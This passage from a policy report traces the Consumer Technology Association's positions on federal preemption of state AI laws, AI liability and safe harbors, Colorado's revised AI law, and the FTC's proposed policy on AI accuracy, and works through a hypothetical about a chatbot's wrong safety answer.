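CTA also opposed the current draft of the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to build location verification into their AI chips. It said nobody had a workable method and asked that NIST study feasibility first. CTA also wanted agencies not to treat AI in cybersecurity products as high-risk, and to leave low-risk health care software, such as scheduling bots, to industry best practices.

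### Preemption since December 2025

Trump took up the issue in an executive order on December 11, 2025. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes his call for "a minimally burdensome national standard." He also directed officials to draft recommendations for a law preempting conflicting state AI laws, according to National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Shapiro praised the order.

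Trump issued an executive order without waiting for Congress to act. Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy* explains that the order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that a Justice Department task force might challenge. It also directed Commerce to announce that states with "onerous" AI laws might lose some broadband funding, and the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state ones. The same order led to the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026.

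The privacy group EPIC has contested each of these federal moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November 2026, EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. An executive order cannot do so by itself, though an agency's regulation sometimes can, but only if Congress has given the agency that power. The FCC's authority therefore matters more than the order's wording.

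The White House sent Congress its recommendations on March 20, 2026. It asked for preemption of state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* lists three areas that states would have to leave alone:

- the development of AI
- the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it
- developers' liability when someone else uses their model unlawfully

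States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, the National Law Review reports. They would also keep control of zoning for AI infrastructure and of their own governments' use of AI. For example, a state could still prosecute someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not tell developers how to test the underlying model.

In *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration’s National AI Framework* (2026), CTA welcomed the administration's recommendations, although they gave it less than it had sought. CTA's own 2023 framework would have preempted every state and local AI regulation. CTA had also asked for limits on state policies that burden data centers, but the zoning exception could let local governments keep data centers out. Winters (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America, called the administration's framework "light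 on substance" and wanted more money for federal and state consumer protection agencies.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That period is far shorter than the ten-year moratorium of 2025, and the bill concentrates on development, where CTA's case is strongest. CTA said the draft "helps advance the conversation" in *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026).

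The draft met immediate opposition. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), the Democratic co-chairs of a House AI commission refused to support the draft as written. Trahan still hoped for action that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026), but little time remained.

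State laws have meanwhile taken effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The different deadlines are an example of the inconsistency CTA complains about, though a company could meet both by reporting within 72 hours. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not burden the startups on whose behalf CTA argues.

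Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but think a federal standard is possible.

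## Who does CTA think should be liable when AI causes harm?

CTA thinks a company should be liable only for harm it could foresee and control, and should get legal protection if it follows a recognized standard. Liability here can mean lawsuits by people who were hurt or enforcement by agencies such as the FTC. CTA often doesn't say which it means, though the difference matters a great deal to anyone who is injured.

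### From "well-suited" to "have not kept pace"

In his November 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Shapiro called US product liability law "well-suited" to questions about AI. Under these laws, most of them state laws, people injured by a defective product can recover money from the companies that made or sold it. As evidence, he said courts had spent decades answering questions raised by new technologies and had generally done it well.

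He also wanted to protect AI companies from "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits." He cited as precedents the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, two 1990s laws that protect online platforms from some copyright and defamation claims. The comparison is imperfect because those laws mainly cover material that a platform's users post, while a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system.

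In October 2025, CTA told OSTP that liability doctrines "have not kept pace" with AI. It said the rules for assigning responsibility were unclear or varied between agencies, and that this uncertainty slowed adoption.

The two positions are partly compatible. Shapiro had also asked policymakers to update product liability laws routinely, and CTA's later complaint was mostly about which company in a chain is responsible, which someone could consider unsettled while still thinking the principles are sound. But Shapiro trusted courts to work out the answers, while in 2025 CTA wanted the administration to "update or clarify" the law because AI systems differ from traditional products. CTA didn't cite any court decision from the two years in between that had gone wrong.

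In the same filing, CTA proposed that a company be liable only if the harm was clearly linked to its actions and to foreseeable risks within its control. Much of this test resembles ordinary negligence law, but it would be narrower than product liability law in that it would exclude liability without fault. In many states, a company that sells a product with a manufacturing defect, which can include the shop that sold it, is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

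CTA reasons that companies will hold back useful products if they must pay for harm they couldn't prevent. The usual reply is that a seller can insure against accidents and spread the cost over many customers, while an injured person may be unable to find out who made the mistake. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of the agency's report on AI accountability, listed the choice between strict and fault-based liability as an open question.

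The word "clearly" could also imply a higher standard of proof than usual, though CTA didn't say whether it wanted one. A person who sues for an injury normally has to show only that the defendant more likely than not caused it.

OSTP could not have adopted this test by itself, because changing state liability law nationwide would take an act of Congress. The White House made a related recommendation in March 2026, that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models.

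### How CTA's safe harbor request changed

CTA's June 2023 comments to NTIA did not ask for a safe harbor, but eight days later CTA told Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn that an express safe harbor "could enhance" AI development. Shapiro described a fuller version that November. In a July 2024 statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Consumer Technology Association (2024) called safe harbors "compliance incentives" that could encourage companies to manage AI risk before anything went wrong. CTA then made the request to the White House in a March 2025 filing and again that October.

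| Date | Audience | What a company would do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Two senators | Follow the AI RMF | Evidence of good faith, and possibly a safe harbor |
| November 2023 | Senate forum | Certify itself, or obtain outside certification, under an accepted standard | A safe harbor |
| July 2024 | Senate committee | Adhere to recognized voluntary standards | A safe harbor or similar incentive |
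| March 2025 | OSTP | Certify itself, or obtain outside certification, under a standard such as the AI RMF or ISO 42001 | A safe harbor |
| October 2025 | OSTP | Follow recognized standards and best practices | A safe harbor or an affirmative defense |
| October 2025 | OSTP, in the part on cybersecurity | Align with the AI RMF and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Treatment as compliant "for AI governance purposes" |

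CTA became firmer about wanting liability protection but vaguer about how a company would qualify. In March 2025, CTA would have required a certificate, which the company could write itself. By October, it would have required only that the company "follow" a standard or "align" with one.

The forms of protection also differ in strength. If following the AI RMF counts only as evidence of good faith, a judge can weigh it against other evidence. An affirmative defense is stronger, because a company that proves it followed the framework wins on that claim. A safe harbor could end the case sooner, depending on how Congress wrote it.

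All of these are harder to apply to the AI RMF than to most standards, because NIST set no threshold for meeting it. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, is a better fit because outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. But the certification would cover how the company manages AI, and a company that does this well can still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

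### What happened to the Colorado precedent

In March 2025, CTA cited a Virginia bill and Colorado's AI Act as state precedents. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill later that month, and Colorado has since repealed its act.

The Colorado act of 2024 required companies using AI for important decisions to take "reasonable care," which they could show by running a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The act also offered the affirmative defense that CTA cited, but it was narrower than CTA's request because a company had to have discovered and fixed the violation in addition to following the framework.

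Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, a replacement for the Colorado AI Act, on May 14, 2026. The original act never took effect. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the start date.

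Colorado's new law has no affirmative defenses, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies have less need for them because the legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care and the required risk management program. Companies must instead tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavorable ones and offer human review.

Colorado's new law also gives companies some protection that doesn't depend on a standard. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that individuals cannot sue under the law and that, until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation before the state acts. The correction period does not cover knowing or repeated violations.

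Colorado has moved closer to CTA on how to divide responsibility. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), developers and deployers share liability based on fault in suits under state discrimination law, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision.

The state was still drafting its rules in October. The attorney general's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a promise is not binding. Any federal safe harbor would have the same weakness if an agency announced it only as enforcement policy.

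### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

CTA had already asked in October 2025 for the FTC to focus on intentional misuse and deception, and to leave alone companies that developed AI in good faith and in line with standards. It also wanted OSTP to support a review of earlier FTC actions, including a 2023 statement on biometric data and two 2024 cases over the sale of location data. CTA said their broad limits on "sensitive data" might impede AI training.

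President Trump's December 2025 order then gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC published its proposal on July 1, 2026, more than three months late. It voted 2 to 0 to approve the notice (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's case against undisclosed steering rests on the premise that AI companies lead people, explicitly or implicitly, to expect that their systems will try to give accurate and useful answers.

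Arnold & Porter describes several limits on this theory. Ordinary "hallucinations," the false answers that AI systems give because of technical limitations, would not break the law by themselves, though a company could get into trouble by misstating how often they occur. A company could also pursue another aim if it told users clearly, though a notice buried in the terms of service might not be enough. It could not defend an undisclosed distortion by saying that state law required it.

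The FTC's main example of such a state law is Colorado's. The agency argues that a developer worried about being held liable when its customers discriminate might quietly change its system's answers. This argument was stronger against the 2024 act, which the December order had singled out, than against the narrower law that replaced it.

The official notice of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the statement as proposed and gives no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

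Some groups wanted the FTC to drop its proposed AI policy altogether. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

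### How CTA replied

In comments filed on July 31, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) supported the goal of trustworthy AI and asked the FTC to clarify the proposal, not withdraw it. However, some of the clarifications it requested would remove most of the proposal.

CTA first asked the FTC to apply the policy only to systems that purport "to solely deliver factual information," and only where consumers could reasonably rely on it. Some limit makes sense, because people may want a system that is funny, imaginative or opinionated. But popular chatbots also write poems and plan parties, so if "solely" is read literally, the policy would not cover them even when they answer factual questions.

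To show that accuracy can conflict with safety, CTA imagined a consumer asking a chatbot whether bleach can be mixed with ammonia. CTA said the purely factual answer is "yes," but a safer answer would explain that the mixture produces a toxic gas. CTA is right that people would expect the warning, but the example doesn't show much of a conflict, because the warning is also true and makes the answer more accurate. A better example would be a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison, since it withholds accurate information for safety.

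CTA wanted a safe harbor for such choices. The FTC had already made an exception for cybersecurity, and CTA asked it to extend this to good-faith efforts to:

- prevent illegal content and content that facilitates violence
- keep users from encountering graphic or sexual material they didn't ask for
- filter content to comply with the law or to protect systems, accounts and data
- warn users about scams and refuse fraudulent transactions

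Unlike CTA's earlier safe harbors, this one would require a company only to act in good faith, not to follow a standard. The third item could also undo part of the FTC's plan. If "applicable law" includes state law, a company that filtered its system's answers to comply with Colorado's law might be protected, even though the FTC had said that complying with state law is no excuse. CTA gave child safety laws as its example and did not discuss Colorado.

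CTA argued that the First Amendment protects developers' editorial discretion in shaping a system's output, and that a vague term such as "ideological objectives" would scare them into making their products blander. It cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws on how social media companies handle users' posts. Courts would still have to decide how far that case applies to text that a model generates. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer works well if a company advertised its chatbot as neutral, but less well if the FTC has to infer that promise merely from the company selling a chatbot.

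CTA therefore wanted Section 5 liability to depend on material misrepresentations, meaning false or misleading claims likely to affect a reasonable consumer's decisions. This is close to existing law, but the FTC can also act against misleading omissions, which CTA's wording doesn't mention. The FTC's theory depends heavily on what companies fail to disclose.

CTA also asked the FTC to divide responsibility by role, so that the company best placed to inform users makes the disclosure and a company that supplies only neutral security tools has no responsibility for a system's output. It asked for examples of adequate disclosures, which would help small companies in particular.

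Finally, CTA said implied preemption was not enough, because companies would probably have to litigate it for years and the FTC had addressed only a limited set of state laws. CTA has a good case, since a state law that requires risk management or transparency can usually coexist with honest disclosure, so the FTC's theory may not affect it. CTA asked the FTC to call on Congress for express preemption, with the exceptions the White House had recommended in March.

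### An illustration: who pays for a wrong answer?

CTA has not published a worked example, so this one is invented. A developer builds a language model. A second company uses it to make a customer service chatbot, and a small hardware store buys the chatbot and adds its own product information. A customer asks whether she can use a bleach cleaner and an ammonia cleaner together. The chatbot says this is safe, she mixes them, and the fumes injure her.

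Under CTA's October 2025 test, the answer depends on where the mistake came from.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| The developer saw this error in testing and released the model without a fix or a warning | The developer |
| The chatbot maker removed the model's safety warnings to keep answers short | The chatbot maker |
| The store uploaded a product sheet that wrongly called the cleaners compatible | The store |
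| Nobody can trace the error | Possibly nobody |

The first three results seem fair. The last is a serious problem, because the customer sees only the chatbot's answer, while the three companies hold the test results, instructions and product data. NTIA warned that people harmed by AI often struggle to prove that AI caused the harm. CTA's test also doesn't cover how to divide the cost if two companies were at fault.

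The FTC would instead consider whether a company had misled customers about the chatbot. Under the proposal, an honest error would not normally violate Section 5. If a disclosure was missing, CTA would hold the company best able to inform the customer responsible. That might well be the store, even if the developer was responsible for the error.

Suppose the developer and the chatbot maker had certified themselves under the AI RMF, and the store had not. If CTA's safe harbor covered injury claims, the customer could not recover from the developer even in the first case. She could still sue the store, but the store did nothing wrong, so she would probably pay for her own treatment. If the developer had an affirmative defense instead, it would have to prove it had followed the framework, and she could cite the failed tests as evidence against it. If the safe harbor covered only government penalties,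 it would not affect her claim.

CTA has not said which of these it wants. The broadest version could hurt the small businesses CTA often speaks for, since an uncertified store might become the only company that people could still sue.

### Objections to safe harbors, and possible replies

Few commenters in NTIA's 2023 inquiry discussed safe harbors, and some of those who did opposed them for AI companies. Senator Dick Durbin urged the government to resist efforts to exempt companies that develop, deploy or use AI "from liability for the harms they cause." Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, said liability waivers "do not seem appropriate" because everyone involved in an AI system should remain accountable. The Future Society, an AI policy group, warned of "liability-washing," in which companies pay for outside audits to escape liability. Self-certification would make this easier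 because companies wouldn't have to satisfy an auditor.

CTA could reply to Durbin that a company must do something to qualify for a safe harbor, unlike a general exemption. Without a safe harbor, a careful company may face the same lawsuits as a careless one, which gives it less reason to spend money on precautions. Fear of liability can also keep useful products off the market. One industry group told NTIA that insurers had long had AI that could assess photographs of car crashes but were afraid to use it.

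CTA partly agrees with Global Partners Digital, which wanted to assign liability to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. They disagree about whether a company in that position should still pay if it followed a standard and someone was hurt anyway.

Rewarding compliance also has precedents. Engine Advocacy, which represents startups, pointed NTIA to the FTC's safe harbor program for children's online privacy. But the FTC must approve the industry group that runs that program, and the group must check its members' practices, so the program is a much better precedent for outside certification than for self-certification. Most of the other support in NTIA's record was for protecting researchers and auditors who test AI systems, not the companies that sell them.

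NTIA did not endorse a particular safe harbor. It said the government should examine the options with input from people affected by AI as well as the companies that would benefit.

CTA could answer much of the criticism if its safe harbor protected companies only from government penalties and required outside certification for high-risk systems. Companies would still have a reason to follow standards, and injured people could still sue. But the cost of certification would be hardest on small companies, and CTA has so far asked that self-certification be enough.
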